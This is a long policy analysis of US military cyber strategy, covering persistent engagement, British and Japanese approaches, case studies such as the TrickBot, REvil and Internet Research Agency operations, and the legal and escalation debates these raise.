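Persistence theorists accept deterrence at this level but not below it, where they find punishment too weak and too rare. Denial has a different weakness, since an intruder who fails usually loses little and can try again. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict* (Jervis and Healey, 2019) catalogs common beliefs about cyber conflict, including that successful defense does not discourage attackers. If that belief is right, denial reduces successful attacks but not attempts, so in practice it amounts to good defense rather than deterrence.

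Norms have wide formal support. In *Cyberspace and Instability*, Chesney, Shires and Smeets (2023) note that a UN working group's final report in 2021 represented almost 100 states, but they also find that UN talks exposed deep disagreement about what stability means and what threatens it. Goldman, in the essay collection *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), calls the norms that UN experts proposed vague and aspirational. Sanctions and indictments are meant to enforce such norms. Persistence theorists think these measures have a poor record as threats but see another use for them. In *U.K. National Cyber Force, Responsible Cyber Power, and Cyber Persistence Theory*, Harknett, Fischerkeller and Goldman (2023) write that military cyber operations can help other agencies bring charges, make arrests and impose sanctions.

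In practice, American officials have not kept the two approaches separate. Some have expected that disrupting adversaries now would discourage later attacks, which is deterrence even if the doctrine calls it something else. Jervis and Healey quote Goldman saying that if you push back over time, "hopefully you'll get a deterrence effect". They also quote John Bolton, then the national security adviser, who wanted to show adversaries that operations against the United States would bring consequences they were unwilling to bear.

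### Cyber conflict as an intelligence contest

Rovner argues that most cyber activity is espionage and covert action with new technology, a view he published after a year as scholar-in-residence at the NSA and Cyber Command. In an intelligence contest, as he defines it, rivals race to collect and use information. They also covertly undermine one another's morale, institutions and alliances, sabotage one another's capabilities, and put assets in place to collect intelligence in a future conflict. *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* (Rovner 2020) defines it more briefly as an effort to steal secrets and exploit them for relative advantage. Such a contest has no clear end, unlike a military contest, which tests physical strength, often in the open, and which a war can settle.

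If this is right, governments should handle most intrusions as they have long handled foreign spies. They catch the spies they can, limit what the rest can reach, and do not expect threats to stop a rival intelligence service. They also sort hostile acts by purpose, as a 2021 essay in War on the Rocks did with two Russian operations. The essay treated the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers reached government agencies through a supplier's software updates, as espionage and recommended stronger defenses. It treated disinformation during elections as covert action, for which some kind of warning signal might be appropriate.

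Rovner also asks governments to accept not knowing who is ahead. An analyst who could read everything two rival intelligence services had collected could see which had gathered more and which had broken into harder targets. She still couldn't tell which was winning, because engineers may fail to reproduce a stolen design and leaders may ignore an excellent report. This is a problem for supporters of persistent engagement, who need some way to tell whether the United States is gaining or losing.

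Rovner agrees with persistence theorists that the contest is open-ended and that deterrence does little to stop it, but he finds it odd that Cyber Command describes it in the language of battle, using terms such as maneuver and munitions. That language could affect decisions. An intelligence service that finds a rival's server may prefer to watch it, because shutting it down ends the flow of information and warns the rival to change its methods. A command that judges itself by how much it disrupts has more reason to shut the server down.

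Harknett and colleagues reply that skeptics judge single operations instead of linked campaigns. Their stronger argument is North Korea, whose theft of money to help pay for missiles fits Rovner's definition poorly. A government that treated such theft as ordinary spying would be tolerating a great deal. *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest*, a scholarly roundtable on Rovner's thesis, asks whether cyber activity needs several categories or follows one coherent logic, and the North Korean thefts suggest that it needs several.

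The objection also applies to persistence theory, which offers its own single logic. In the collection by MacColl and colleagues, Neil Ashdown argues that the theory reflects the preoccupations of the American military, citing the theory's firm distinction between cyber operations and intelligence work.

### Defense first

Healey and Snyder would rather build the borders that cyberspace lacks. Earlier work by Jervis and Healey helps explain why this might be possible. People made cyberspace and can change it. Some of its features, such as network speed, are close to physical facts, but others have already changed, and identifying an attacker, for example, has become far easier. A task force at Columbia University studied 50 years of defensive innovations to find those that help defenders most, at the largest scale and lowest cost.

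For example, several attacks in 2017 used an exploit called EternalBlue. Microsoft's patch closed the flaw on every machine that installed it, no matter who attacked next, which raiding one gang's servers could not have done. But NotPetya, one of those attacks, could also spread with stolen passwords, so a patched machine was still at risk if it shared a network with an infected one. Segmentation, which divides a network into parts with controlled connections between them, limits that kind of spread. Owners also need backups and a rehearsed way to restore machines that an attacker destroys.

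A Carnegie Endowment paper on Russia's cyber operations takes the argument for recovery further, describing attacks on civilian infrastructure as largely inevitable and recoverable. It warns that treating them as preventable by military threats may divert effort from preparing for them. The paper cites Ukraine's experience since 2014 and the history of air campaigns, which rarely forced a society to submit. On this view, governments should worry less about deterring even the most destructive attacks and more about restoring power afterwards.

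Persistence theorists also value defense. Harknett and his co-author Monica Kello, in the same British collection, call favorable conditions in a country's own networks the first essential element of cyber campaigning. They would add operations abroad, partly because teams that watch attackers at work can warn the next target. Spending on defense at home cannot easily provide the knowledge those teams gain. But hunt forward operations can supply some of it without breaking into an adversary's systems, so someone who favors putting defense first could accept them and reject the rest of defend forward.

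The harder problem for the defense-first view is who pays for security. Private companies own most of the networks, and when one neglects its security, its customers often suffer the damage. Public spending alone won't fix that, so putting defense first probably requires laws that companies would resist. It also leaves attackers free to keep trying with little risk or expense.

### Britain's doctrine of cognitive effect

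Britain has operated its National Cyber Force since 2020, staffed by people from the armed forces, a defense laboratory, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service. The force set out its approach in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (National Cyber Force, 2023). It says its operations must be accountable (obeying domestic and international law), precise (hitting their targets with careful timing) and calibrated (taking account of wider effects, including escalation).

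Like Cyber Command, the force operates daily and links its operations into campaigns. It differs most in its aim, which under its "doctrine of cognitive effect" is to weaken adversaries' confidence in their data and equipment, and with it their ability to plan. A criminal who loses a server may replace it by the next day, but if his messages arrive late and his files contain odd errors, he may spend weeks looking for a fault or begin to suspect his colleagues. The force reports that it often gets its best results by making systems work badly over time, and it sometimes wants to keep the target from knowing about an operation at all.

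Goldman, who helped write Cyber Command's 2018 vision, describes American campaigns as contesting malicious activity and resetting conditions in cyberspace, and British ones as aiming mainly to affect people's perceptions. The American military also separates cyber operations from information operations, which aim to influence what people believe, and has different authorities for each. Britain's National Cyber Force routinely combines them.

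The force is also warier of repeatedly targeting the same adversary, which it warns can simply encourage better protection. It prefers tailored operations against a changing list of targets, and it rarely gets involved where diplomacy, policing or other established tools would work best. British ministers approve its operations, and the foreign and defense secretaries are jointly accountable for them, whereas the American defense secretary reportedly has delegated authority.

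Britain's National Cyber Force is also cautious about deterrence, seeing only limited evidence that cyber operations can be a main source of it. RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force’s ‘Responsible Cyber Power in Practice’* concludes that the force rejects deterrence by punishment, although its posture implies deterrence by denial.

Harknett and colleagues welcomed the British document as support for persistence theory, arguing that two countries had independently reached the same conclusions. But the two are unusually close partners, and their intelligence chiefs had committed in 2021 to combined cyber operations. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the structure of cyberspace forces the same strategy on everyone.

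Ashdown also sees a difference in purpose between persistence theory, which aims to make an adversary's activity inconsequential whatever the adversary decides, and the British approach, which aims to change the adversary's behavior. He attributes the British approach to compromise and limited resources, and thinks persistence theory would be daunting for a middle-sized power to put into practice.

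Whether the British approach works is particularly hard to check. The National Cyber Force admits that it can more easily see a machine malfunction than find out whether the malfunction kept an adversary from its goal. Outsiders have even less evidence, because the force generally does not acknowledge its operations. The force also funded the collection in which Ashdown and Goldman assess it.

### Japan's active cyber defense law

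Japan's parliament passed its active cyber defense law on 16 May 2025, which *New Legislation Signals Japan’s Shift to “Active” Cyber Defense* presents as a break with a passive, reactive policy. The program began on 1 October 2026, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026). Police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, can now break into the servers involved and delete harmful programs when they detect signs of an attack. A senior official quoted in TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始* (2026) compared this to "enemy base strike capability", the Japanese term for the ability to hit an opponent's bases before an attack lands.

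The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025), by an expert who testified to parliament on the bill, likens Japan's policy to persistent engagement and predicts a round-the-clock struggle. The legal powers it describes are much narrower than this comparison suggests. Police may enter a server when they suspect an attack and immediate action is needed to prevent serious harm. The military joins in only if the prime minister designates a sophisticated foreign attack on government systems, critical infrastructure, or Japanese or American military systems in Japan. An independent commission must approve the intrusion beforehand, except in emergencies, and officials must consult the foreign minister before entering a system abroad.

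Japan's law therefore authorizes a response to a particular threat, whereas Cyber Command runs continuous campaigns to keep the initiative. In Japan, police have a leading role, and a body outside the chain of command approves responses. The law also requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report their essential systems and any attacks on them or face penalties, while persistent engagement relies on companies' cooperation. By adding these requirements, Japan has combined a limited form of defend forward with part of the defense-first program.

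The Japanese constitution protects the secrecy of communications, which complicates the search for hostile servers. The country's new cybersecurity law requires consent to collect messages that stay within Japan. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan’s New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*, officials will look for threats in internet addresses and traffic patterns, not in what people write. These collection powers do not start until 23 November 2027, according to *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) by the security company Recorded Future, so for now Japan can enter hostile servers more freely than it can search for them. Recorded Future expects the main constraint to be how quickly officials can connect scattered clues.

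Skills may be another constraint. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* describes assessments that found that Japan had limited capacity for offensive cyber operations. The program also had a difficult start. ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026) reports that on 6 November the government announced a package worth about $63 million, after breaches at dozens of companies and agencies. The package strengthens the power to enter hackers' servers, but much of the money is for rescue teams and help for vulnerable companies. Five weeks is too short a time to judge the law.

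### Where the views part

The first disagreement is about whether contact between rivals leads to escalation. Persistence theorists expect rivals to learn one another's limits. Jervis and Healey think disruption might use up an adversary's resources and calm the rivalry, or each side might answer a little more strongly than it was hit, so that both grow bolder. They therefore wanted the United States to treat the policy as an experiment and to set up military hotlines. Rovner is less worried, because states sometimes tolerate covert action as a safer substitute for war. He suggests that a cyber operation could help a leader who feels pressure to act in a crisis but wants to avoid force.

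People also disagree about whether disruption reduces harm. Supporters of persistent engagement say that an adversary who has to rebuild has less time to attack. Jervis and Healey reply that hacking tools are cheap and easy to replace. The National Cyber Force prefers to degrade systems partly because it has a similar concern. Japan's law depends on the more modest claim that deleting a malicious program can stop the attack that was about to use it. Supporters of putting defense first say that the harm depends mostly on how well the victim has prepared.

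The views also differ on whether the adversary must be someone a state can bargain with. Deterrence requires an opponent who understands a threat and has something to lose. Agreed competition requires one who notices patterns of restraint and responds to them. The British preference for hidden effects makes this harder. Rovner thinks no mixture of threats and promises will stop a rival intelligence service from spying, although he allows for tacit tolerance. Defensive measures such as patches and backups don't depend on the attacker's understanding or consent.

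## What the operations have done and on whose networks

Cyber Command's operations take three main forms. Hunt forward teams search the networks of partner countries that invite them, and publish some of the malware they find. Other operations disrupt the servers and accounts that adversaries use, usually without asking the machines' owners or the host countries' governments. The command also supports other parts of the government, in work ranging from FBI investigations to airstrikes. The command speaks fairly openly about the invited searches, but most public knowledge of the disruption comes from anonymous officials.

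### How a hunt forward operation works

U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber 101* explains that the Cyber National Mission Force supplies all the American personnel for hunt forward operations, and that they search beside the host's specialists. They share what they learn with the host, agencies such as the FBI, and private companies. The command calls these operations strictly defensive.

Publishing the malware extends the effect beyond the host country, because security companies can then update their products to detect it, and anyone still using it has to alter or replace it. From 2018 through 2022, the command ran more than two dozen of these operations in 16 countries and released more than 90 samples. In 2021, after the SolarWinds breach, the command and the federal cybersecurity agency conducted a joint search and found eight files that the command attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence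 service.

The number of samples is a poor measure of how much trouble each release caused, because an attacker might need an afternoon to disguise a known program or months to replace a whole set of tools. Publication also alerts the intruder that someone has found him. The command says that 11 operations in nine countries helped defend the 2020 American elections, but it doesn't explain how.

### Ukraine before the invasion

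The largest deployment up to that time went to Ukraine. In October 2021 George Dubynski, a deputy minister of digital transformation, noticed that Russian hackers he was following had changed their nicknames and left their usual chat rooms. He asked Washington for help. Embassies and lawyers normally spend months settling which networks a team may search, but the two sides agreed in 30 days, according to The Record's *Ukraine says joint mission with US derailed Moscow’s cyberattacks*. An earlier report in The Record says the first Americans arrived in December to survey the site. The team then grew to about 40.

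The Cyber National Mission Force's *Before the Invasion* (2022) says that Navy and Marine Corps operators searched several networks that the Ukrainian government had opened to them. A few weeks into the search they found a program that, like NotPetya, looked like ransomware but was built to destroy files permanently. Russia began destructive attacks in mid-January, while the team was still there. The Americans helped analyze the attacks and passed the results to US agencies and companies. They left days before Russia invaded on 24 February 2022 and continued to help remotely. In July the force and Ukraine's security service published more technical signs of Russian malware.

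Illia Vitiuk, who headed that service's cyber division, later said the mission had derailed many Russian attacks, though some succeeded. Unlike most accounts of Cyber Command's work, this one comes from named officials on both sides. Both sides had reasons to praise the mission, since Ukraine relied on American support and the command was promoting its program. Dubynski recalled the teams finding 90 samples in Ukraine, but he may have confused this figure with the similar total the command says it published from all its missions in five years.

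Russia's weak performance has other explanations. Ukraine had spent a decade strengthening its networks, and Russian leaders may have spared the power grid because they expected to govern the country within days. An American official quoted in Bloomberg's *U.S. Sent Cyber Team to Lithuania Over Russia Hacking Threat* (2022) was surprised to see no sign of a coordinated plan. One major attack did take down part of the satellite company Viasat's network as the invasion began, cutting off thousands of customers in Ukraine. More than a year later, Vitiuk's teams were still responding to at least a dozen serious incidents a day. The mission probably weakened the first wave of attacks, but nobody outside the two governments can say by how much.

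Some American help went beyond invited defense. In 2022 Nakasone told Sky News that the United States had carried out offensive, defensive and information operations in support of Ukraine. MSSP Alert describes his statement as the first official acknowledgment of such operations.

### The Internet Research Agency in 2018

The first well-known disruption under the new doctrine targeted the Internet Research Agency, a St. Petersburg company whose employees posed as Americans on social media and inflamed political disputes. Cyber Command cut off its internet access on the day of the November 2018 midterm elections and for about a day afterward, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Los Angeles Times (2019). Officials said they wanted to prevent a disinformation campaign casting doubt on the results during the vote count. Since October, American operatives had also been sending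 messages to the company's employees and to hackers in Russian military intelligence, letting them know that the United States knew their real names.

These details came from anonymous officials, and Cyber Command and the NSA declined to comment. Radio Farda's *U.S. Cyber Force Cut Internet Access To Russian 'Troll Factory'* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the outage. Trump said in a July 2020 interview that he had authorized the attack, but the account of its effects still rests on unnamed officials. They said that employees complained to their system administrators and that the messages disturbed some managers enough to start a search for leakers.

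Whether any of this protected the election is much less clear. Senator Mike Rounds said that without Cyber Command there would have been "some very serious cyber incursions". Buchanan (2019), in *What to Make of Cyber Command’s Operation Against the Internet Research Agency*, found this hard to square with how hacking works, because intruders would have broken in months before election day. He offered three explanations for the quiet election:

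- Russia had planned to use only the Internet Research Agency, and Cyber Command stopped it.
- Russia had planned a wider campaign, and Cyber Command stopped that too, partly through operations that remain secret.
- Russia had mostly chosen to hold back, perhaps to save its effort for the 2020 presidential election.

Buchanan thought no one could decide between them from public information. He also pointed out that the task was unusually easy, since the company was probably a softer target than a Russian intelligence service and the disruption had to last only two days.

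The officials also disagreed about the attack's purpose. One was content to add "a little friction" and sow confusion. Another doubted that such operations would persuade Russia's leaders to stop interfering in elections. Global Voices reported that Russian legislators cited the attack in the following months as a reason for tighter state control of the country's internet.

### TrickBot in 2020

TrickBot was a botnet, a large group of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Its Russian-speaking operators sold access to other criminals, who often used it to deliver ransomware. In the fall of 2020, American officials worried that someone would use it to lock up voter registration systems. Cyber Command and Microsoft each acted against it within a few weeks, and Microsoft said its effort was separate from the government's.

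Cyber Command apparently acted first. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that in late September someone had twice told the infected computers to disconnect from the gang's servers, and had added millions of fake victim records to the gang's database. On 9 October The Washington Post attributed this to Cyber Command, citing four anonymous officials. CyberScoop's *Cyber Command, Microsoft take action against TrickBot botnet before Election Day* cited one anonymous official, who may have been one of those four. Officials told the Post they did not expect to dismantle TrickBot and hoped only to distract its operators for a while.

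Microsoft announced its own action on 12 October, after a federal court in Virginia allowed it to disable the gang's servers. It worked with security companies, internet providers and the businesses that hosted the servers. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that by 18 October the company had disabled 62 of the 69 servers it first identified and 58 of the 59 the gang then tried to add, a total of 120 out of 128, or 94%.

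That figure describes the results of Microsoft's operation, so citing it as a military success is a mistake. It also counts the servers that controlled the botnet, not the infected computers. Within days, the gang had tried to add almost as many servers as it started with, and the percentage stayed high only because Microsoft kept returning to court.

The best separate evidence on Cyber Command's action comes from Alex Holden, a security researcher watching the gang. On 10 October, two days before Microsoft's announcement, KrebsOnSecurity quoted him as saying the gang's ransomware operations were "pretty much back in full swing". The operators had lost contact with many computers, but they still had data stolen from more than 2.7 million systems. Some were discussing ransoms of as much as 150% of a victim's annual revenue, instead of the usual 10% or so, to recover their losses.

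By late October, after early doubts, CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* (2020) reported signs that the combined pressure was working, and Microsoft saw the gang turning to a rival group for help spreading its malware. But the botnet survived. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), at the security company Check Point, counted more than 140,000 victims in the 11 months after the takedown and ranked TrickBot as the most common malware family in May, June and September 2021. That November, computers infected with TrickBot also began to spread Emotet, a botnet that police in several countries had taken down in January.

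TrickBot's operators shut it down themselves on 24 February 2022. The Record's *TrickBot gang shuts down botnet after months of inactivity* (2022) attributes this mainly to security products having become good at detecting the aging malware and to the Conti ransomware gang having recruited several of TrickBot's leading members. Conti put former TrickBot developers to work on a replacement. American authorities had arrested two of the gang's programmers in 2021. CyberScoop's *TrickBot malware suddenly got quiet, researchers say* attributes a "significant dent" in TrickBot's operations to the takedowns and prosecutions combined. How much Cyber Command contributed to that is unknown, but its operation alone seems to have achieved roughly what officials had said they wanted, a short distraction before an election.

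### REvil in 2021

REvil, another Russian-speaking ransomware gang, attacked the meat producer JBS in June 2021. In July it attacked the software company Kaseya, spreading malware to hundreds of organizations. Two intelligence and military operations then contributed to the gang's collapse. *REvil Is Down* (Alperovitch and Ward, 2021) explains how the two operations interacted.

A foreign intelligence service had secretly broken into the REvil gang's servers, probably to gather information. It obtained a key for unlocking victims' files, and the FBI later gave that key to Kaseya. REvil went offline on its own in July, after one of its members disappeared, and returned in September. Cyber Command then used information from the foreign service to block access to the website where REvil pressured victims to pay by naming them.

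REvil realized something was wrong and searched its servers. It found nothing at first, but a day later it discovered traces of the earlier intrusion. One of its leaders, who used the name 0_neday, described these events on a criminal forum as they happened. On 17 October he wrote that someone was looking for him, wished everyone luck and left, and the gang shut down.

Alperovitch and Ward conclude that the disruption alone would not have been enough, since REvil kept working after it noticed the problem. The gang became frightened when it discovered that someone might have identified its members. That supports a role for military operations, but as a way to help police and prosecutors threaten people with arrest. Fischerkeller and Harknett, by contrast, usually emphasize that disruption can work without changing anyone's mind.

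The forum posts are unusually direct evidence of how a target reacted, but the evidence about who acted against REvil is weaker. The Reuters story in Arab News' *Governments turn tables on ransomware gang REvil by pushing it offline* (2021) relied on one unnamed person for the foreign partner's role. The Washington Post got its account of Cyber Command's part from several American officials, according to Slashdot's *A US/Foreign Government Operation Hijacked the Servers of a Major Ransomware Gang*. A named source, Secret Service adviser Tom Kellermann, linked the FBI and Cyber Command to the operation in Computing's *REvil ransomware gang taken down in multi-country operation*.

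In December 2021 Nakasone confirmed in general terms that the military had acted against ransomware groups. "We have imposed costs," he said, in an interview described in CyberScoop's *Cyber Command boss acknowledges US military actions against ransomware groups*. Lonergan and Zabierek (2021), in *Cyber Command Is in the Ransomware Game*, saw this as a change of approach that left unsettled what role the military should have against criminals.

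Other agencies followed up quickly. On 8 November the Justice Department unsealed charges against two hackers and announced that it had recovered about $6 million in ransoms, while police in Romania and Kuwait arrested five people linked to REvil. In January 2022 Russia's security service raided the homes of 14 suspected members. But by April REvil's servers were running again and new victims had appeared. The Record's *Researchers warn of REvil return after January arrests in Russia* (2022) quotes researchers who found that whoever was responsible had the gang's original source code, but who could not tell whether the same people were involved. One analyst suspected that Russia had lost interest in the case after the invasion of Ukraine ended its talks with Washington on cybersecurity. A Russian court later convicted four members and released them for time served, according to CyberScoop's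 *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*.

### Support to other agencies and to armed operations

Much of Cyber Command's support for other agencies is information. Rudd told the Senate that the command and the NSA help the FBI and the Treasury disrupt ransomware and cryptocurrency theft. A voluntary program with more than a hundred companies passes warnings in both directions, which has helped network owners close vulnerabilities and remove intruders. The command also helps track and disrupt the supply chain that brings fentanyl into the United States. When this work leads to an arrest or a seized account, the military's contribution usually isn't made public.

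Support to armed operations has become more prominent. Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026) reports that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has acknowledged the command's role in operations against Iranian nuclear facilities and in the removal of Nicolás Maduro from Venezuela. The command has since taken part in the war with Iran. In these cases a cyber operation serves someone else's plan, for instance by denying the enemy data before an attack. It succeeds if it helps the mission, even if it does nothing to reduce hacking against the United States.

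Outsiders find it hard to judge even the visible effects. Trump said a cyberattack caused the power cuts during the Venezuelan operation. Experts cited by Otto thought cyber operations might have played a part, but that the physical attacks alone could explain the blackout.

### What the totals count

The command has published more figures about hunt forward operations than about anything else it does in foreign networks. It deployed 22 hunt forward missions in 2023, according to testimony that Haugh gave in April 2024 (Demarest, 2024, *Secretive US cyber force deployed 22 times to aid foreign governments*). The missions went to 17 countries (The Record, 2024, *22 ‘hunt forward’ missions deployed overseas in 2023, Cyber Command leader says*). MeriTalk (2024) has figures for 2018 and 2024 from Major General Lorna Mahlock, who led the Cyber National Mission Force.

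| Year | Hunt forward deployments | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 5 | MeriTalk |
| 2020 | 11, in 9 countries | U.S. Cyber Command |
| 2021 | 9 | The Record |
| 2023 | 22, in 17 countries | The Record |
| 2024 | About 25, as estimated in September | MeriTalk |
| 2025 | More than two dozen | Rudd |

The number of deployments per year grew quickly until 2023 and has since levelled off at around 25. Mahlock counted more than 60 deployments to 28 countries by September 2024, and Rudd counted more than 100 to over 30 countries by April 2026. The number of countries rose by only a few, so most of the roughly 40 added deployments must have gone to places where the command's teams had already worked, which fits the doctrine's assumption that intruders will come back.

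The overall totals are much larger and harder to interpret. Rudd told the House Armed Services Committee that the command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, 25% more than in 2024, but he did not break the figure down. A year earlier, Hartman had reported over 6,000 successful "operations" in 2024, also up roughly 25%, according to Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Increasing Operations, Acting Commander Says* (2025). Dividing 8,000 by 1.25 gives 6,400, so Rudd's "missions" and Hartman's "operations" are probably the same thing.

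Eight thousand missions a year is about 22 a day. Most of them must be far smaller than the deployment to Ukraine, which took dozens of people and about two months. A mission could be a search of one military network, a single entry into a foreign server, or a task for another command during a war. A campaign against one gang might count as one mission or a hundred. The rise could therefore reflect more disruption of hackers, more support for wars, or counting in smaller units, and it does not measure how much pressure adversaries feel.

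The total also doesn't show how much work the command turned away. Sutton said in September 2026 that commanders' requests for cyber operations far exceeded the supply, and she named expanding the supply as her single priority. A shortage is especially harmful to a doctrine of continuous action, because an adversary can use any pause to rebuild.

### Consent and sovereignty

Consent settles the main legal question about hunt forward operations. A government may invite foreign teams onto its networks and decide where they can look, but it still has to trust them. An American team searching for Russian intruders also learns how the network is built and where it is weak, and the head of Cyber Command also runs the NSA. Demarest notes that some hosts keep the cooperation secret. A government that distrusts the United States will probably not invite a team, so adversaries can operate in its networks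 with little risk of meeting one.

The Internet Research Agency's network was in Russia, whose government was unlikely to consent. Many other targets are in third countries that have no part in the dispute, because hackers rent servers wherever it is convenient and hijack other people's equipment. Microsoft found TrickBot's servers around the world, some of them running on infected devices such as routers. The infected computers that received Cyber Command's instruction to disconnect belonged to the gang's victims, whom nobody had asked for permission. The same difficulty arises with any botnet, including those of QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored group that sells hacking services. Kovacs (2026), in *US Disrupts Chinese Hacking Platform Used in Military and Critical Infrastructure Attacks*, reports that the American government disrupted QTFY's botnets in August.

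States disagree about whether such operations violate international law. All accept that sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, applies in some way to computers there. France's armed forces ministry said in 2019 that a state breaches French sovereignty if it attacks French systems or produces effects on French territory by digital means. Britain's attorney general had taken a narrower view in 2018. He recognized a ban on coercive interference in matters a state is entitled to decide for itself, but he saw no separate rule against entering another state's networks. In 2020 the Pentagon's top lawyer came close to the British position, finding too little consistent state practice to show a general ban on cyber operations in another state's territory without its consent.

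Suppose Cyber Command deletes a Russian gang's files from a rented server in Lyon, and nothing else in France is affected. This could be unlawful on the French view, even though it helped France, but would probably be lawful on the British view, because nobody coerced the French government. American lawyers could try to justify the operation as a response to Russian wrongdoing, but that would excuse action only against Russia. To justify acting in France, they would have to show that France had failed in some duty to stop the gang, and states disagree about how far any such duty extends.

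### Friction with allies

In 2019 Max Smeets, Harknett's co-author on cyber campaigns, raised a more political objection, warning that a strategy meant to cause friction for adversaries could also cause friction with allies, whose networks adversaries often use. His example was an operation against the Islamic State in which Cyber Command wiped propaganda from a server in Germany. The German government received some kind of notice, but the Americans did not ask for its consent in advance, which caused frustration in Berlin.

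Smeets also expected allies to lose intelligence. An allied spy service may be watching a server that Cyber Command shuts down. The ally then loses its source and may have to replace the tools it was using there. Adversaries could exploit this by working through countries where an American operation would cause the most trouble. Smeets proposed that allies agree beforehand on when one of them may act in another's networks and how to give warning.

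Disrupting a network can end an ally's access to it, as the REvil case shows. The foreign service had carefully hidden its intrusion, and the gang found it only because Cyber Command's disruption prompted a search. That ended any chance of watching REvil through those servers. The service had supplied the information for the disruption, so it may well have accepted the risk, but an ally that nobody consulted would not have had that choice. Losing a source also harms Cyber Command. Rudd told senators that there was no substitute for the intelligence it gets under Section 702, the law that allows the government to collect foreigners' communications with the help of American companies.

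A defender of the doctrine could reply that the adversary has already violated the ally's sovereignty by operating on its networks, and that the ally benefits when someone stops it. Asking permission takes time and increases the number of people who might leak the plan. The dual hat also helps with the intelligence problem, because one officer can weigh the value of watching a server against the value of disrupting it. But that officer may not know what allied services are doing on the server, and Smeets was concerned about their losses as well as American ones.

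The argument about speed is weaker than it sounds, at least for botnets. Microsoft, which had a court order, asked providers to shut down TrickBot servers and sometimes had a new one offline within three hours of finding it. One provider acted in less than six minutes. These providers cooperated, and one in Russia might have ignored the order. But when the provider is in a friendly country, the United States can often get the server shut down without secretly entering it.

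Allies have also moved closer to the American position since 2019. Japan now allows its police and military to enter hostile servers abroad, and in November 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Britain's military cyber force had begun to operate where adversaries prepare their attacks. These changes make agreement among allies more urgent. Rudd says foreign hackers frequently work through American-owned networks, so a British or Japanese team that follows an intruder to the source may end up on a server in Virginia. Washington has itself argued that entering another country's network without consent is not always unlawful.

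## Does constant contact cause escalation?

Rivals who meet every day in the same networks may learn one another's limits or provoke each other into harsher attacks, depending on the type of feedback between them. Feedback is negative when reactions to a disturbance bring a system back to where it was, as a thermostat does with room temperature. It is positive when the reactions carry the system further away, as when a driver on ice turns the wheel slightly and the car spins. A rivalry is stable if negative feedback dominates, although two states in a stable rivalry could still settle at a high level of theft.

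### Gain and lag

Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, borrow two measures from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with self-regulating systems. Gain is the ratio of a reaction to whatever set it off. Suppose that each American operation does 1.2 times as much damage as the Russian operation it answers, and that each Russian reply does 0.7 times as much damage as the American one before it. A full exchange then multiplies the damage by 1.2 × 0.7, or 0.84. An operation that did 100 units of damage leads, five exchanges later, to one that does about 42. If Russia's ratio were 0.9, the product would be 1.08, and the damage would grow to about 147. (These ratios are only illustrations. Nobody has measured the real ones.)

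In these terms, persistent engagement raises the American ratio. If that ratio is 1.2, the rivalry calms down only if American pressure pushes Russia's ratio below about 0.83. Supporters think this can happen because an adversary under pressure has to put more resources into defense. Critics think the pressure could raise Russia's ratio too.

The lag between an event and the reaction to it can be long in cyberspace, because the victim has to find the intrusion, work out who was responsible and decide what to do. An attack that looks unprovoked may be a response to an operation from the year before. Governments also classify their operations, so few people on either side know what both sides did.

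Constant contact can affect escalation within cyberspace, such as moving from copying files to destroying them, differently from escalation into armed force. Healey and Singh judge that conflict within cyberspace has constantly intensified but, as of early 2025, had not escalated beyond it. Most scholars on both sides of the debate accept something close to that description, but they disagree about why it is so and how long it will last.

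### Why Healey and Snyder expect no equilibrium

Healey and Snyder give several examples of rivalries that stay stable without goodwill or agreement because neither side gains by pushing further. The political scientist Robert Gilpin argued that empires stop expanding when further gains cost more than they bring in, since projecting power gets more expensive farther from home. Rivals can also reach a balance when a dollar spent on defense more than offsets a dollar spent on attack. In the Cold War, each superpower knew that the other could still retaliate after absorbing a nuclear strike.

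Healey and Snyder find no such self-enforcing equilibrium in cyberspace and expect none soon. Distance barely hinders hackers, and the main powers have grown used to easy gains at little apparent risk. Any stability therefore has to come from how the rivals treat each other, and Healey and Snyder think the nearest model for this is tit-for-tat, a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player always scores higher by defecting, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. In a 1980 experiment, Robert Axelrod found that this strategy won when the players met repeatedly with no fixed end.

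Tit-for-tat depends on both players being able to tell cooperation from defection. If two players use it and one misreads a single friendly move, they punish each other in alternate rounds until another mistake breaks the pattern. Healey and Snyder expect frequent misreading in cyberspace, because each government regards its own operations as acceptable and the other side's as treachery. According to American intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin saw the Panama Papers, a leak of financial records, and the Olympic doping scandal as American attacks on Russia. Washington did not count either as a move in the exchange, but Putin's belief was part of his reason for interfering in the 2016 election. That interference led to Cyber Command's operation against the Internet Research Agency.

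The rivals also want different things. Each wants more than to protect its own power grid, which makes it harder for them to agree to leave one another's grids alone. Healey and Snyder think Putin needs to disrupt the West to feel secure, and that Xi Jinping believes China must steal technology and be able to threaten American infrastructure. The United States has the strongest cyber forces and is reluctant to give up any advantage over such opponents. Governments also misread each other's signals. Beijing might see a Treasury sanction, a military intrusion and an unflattering American news story about a Chinese leader as parts of one campaign, even if the Americans involved had never spoken to each other.

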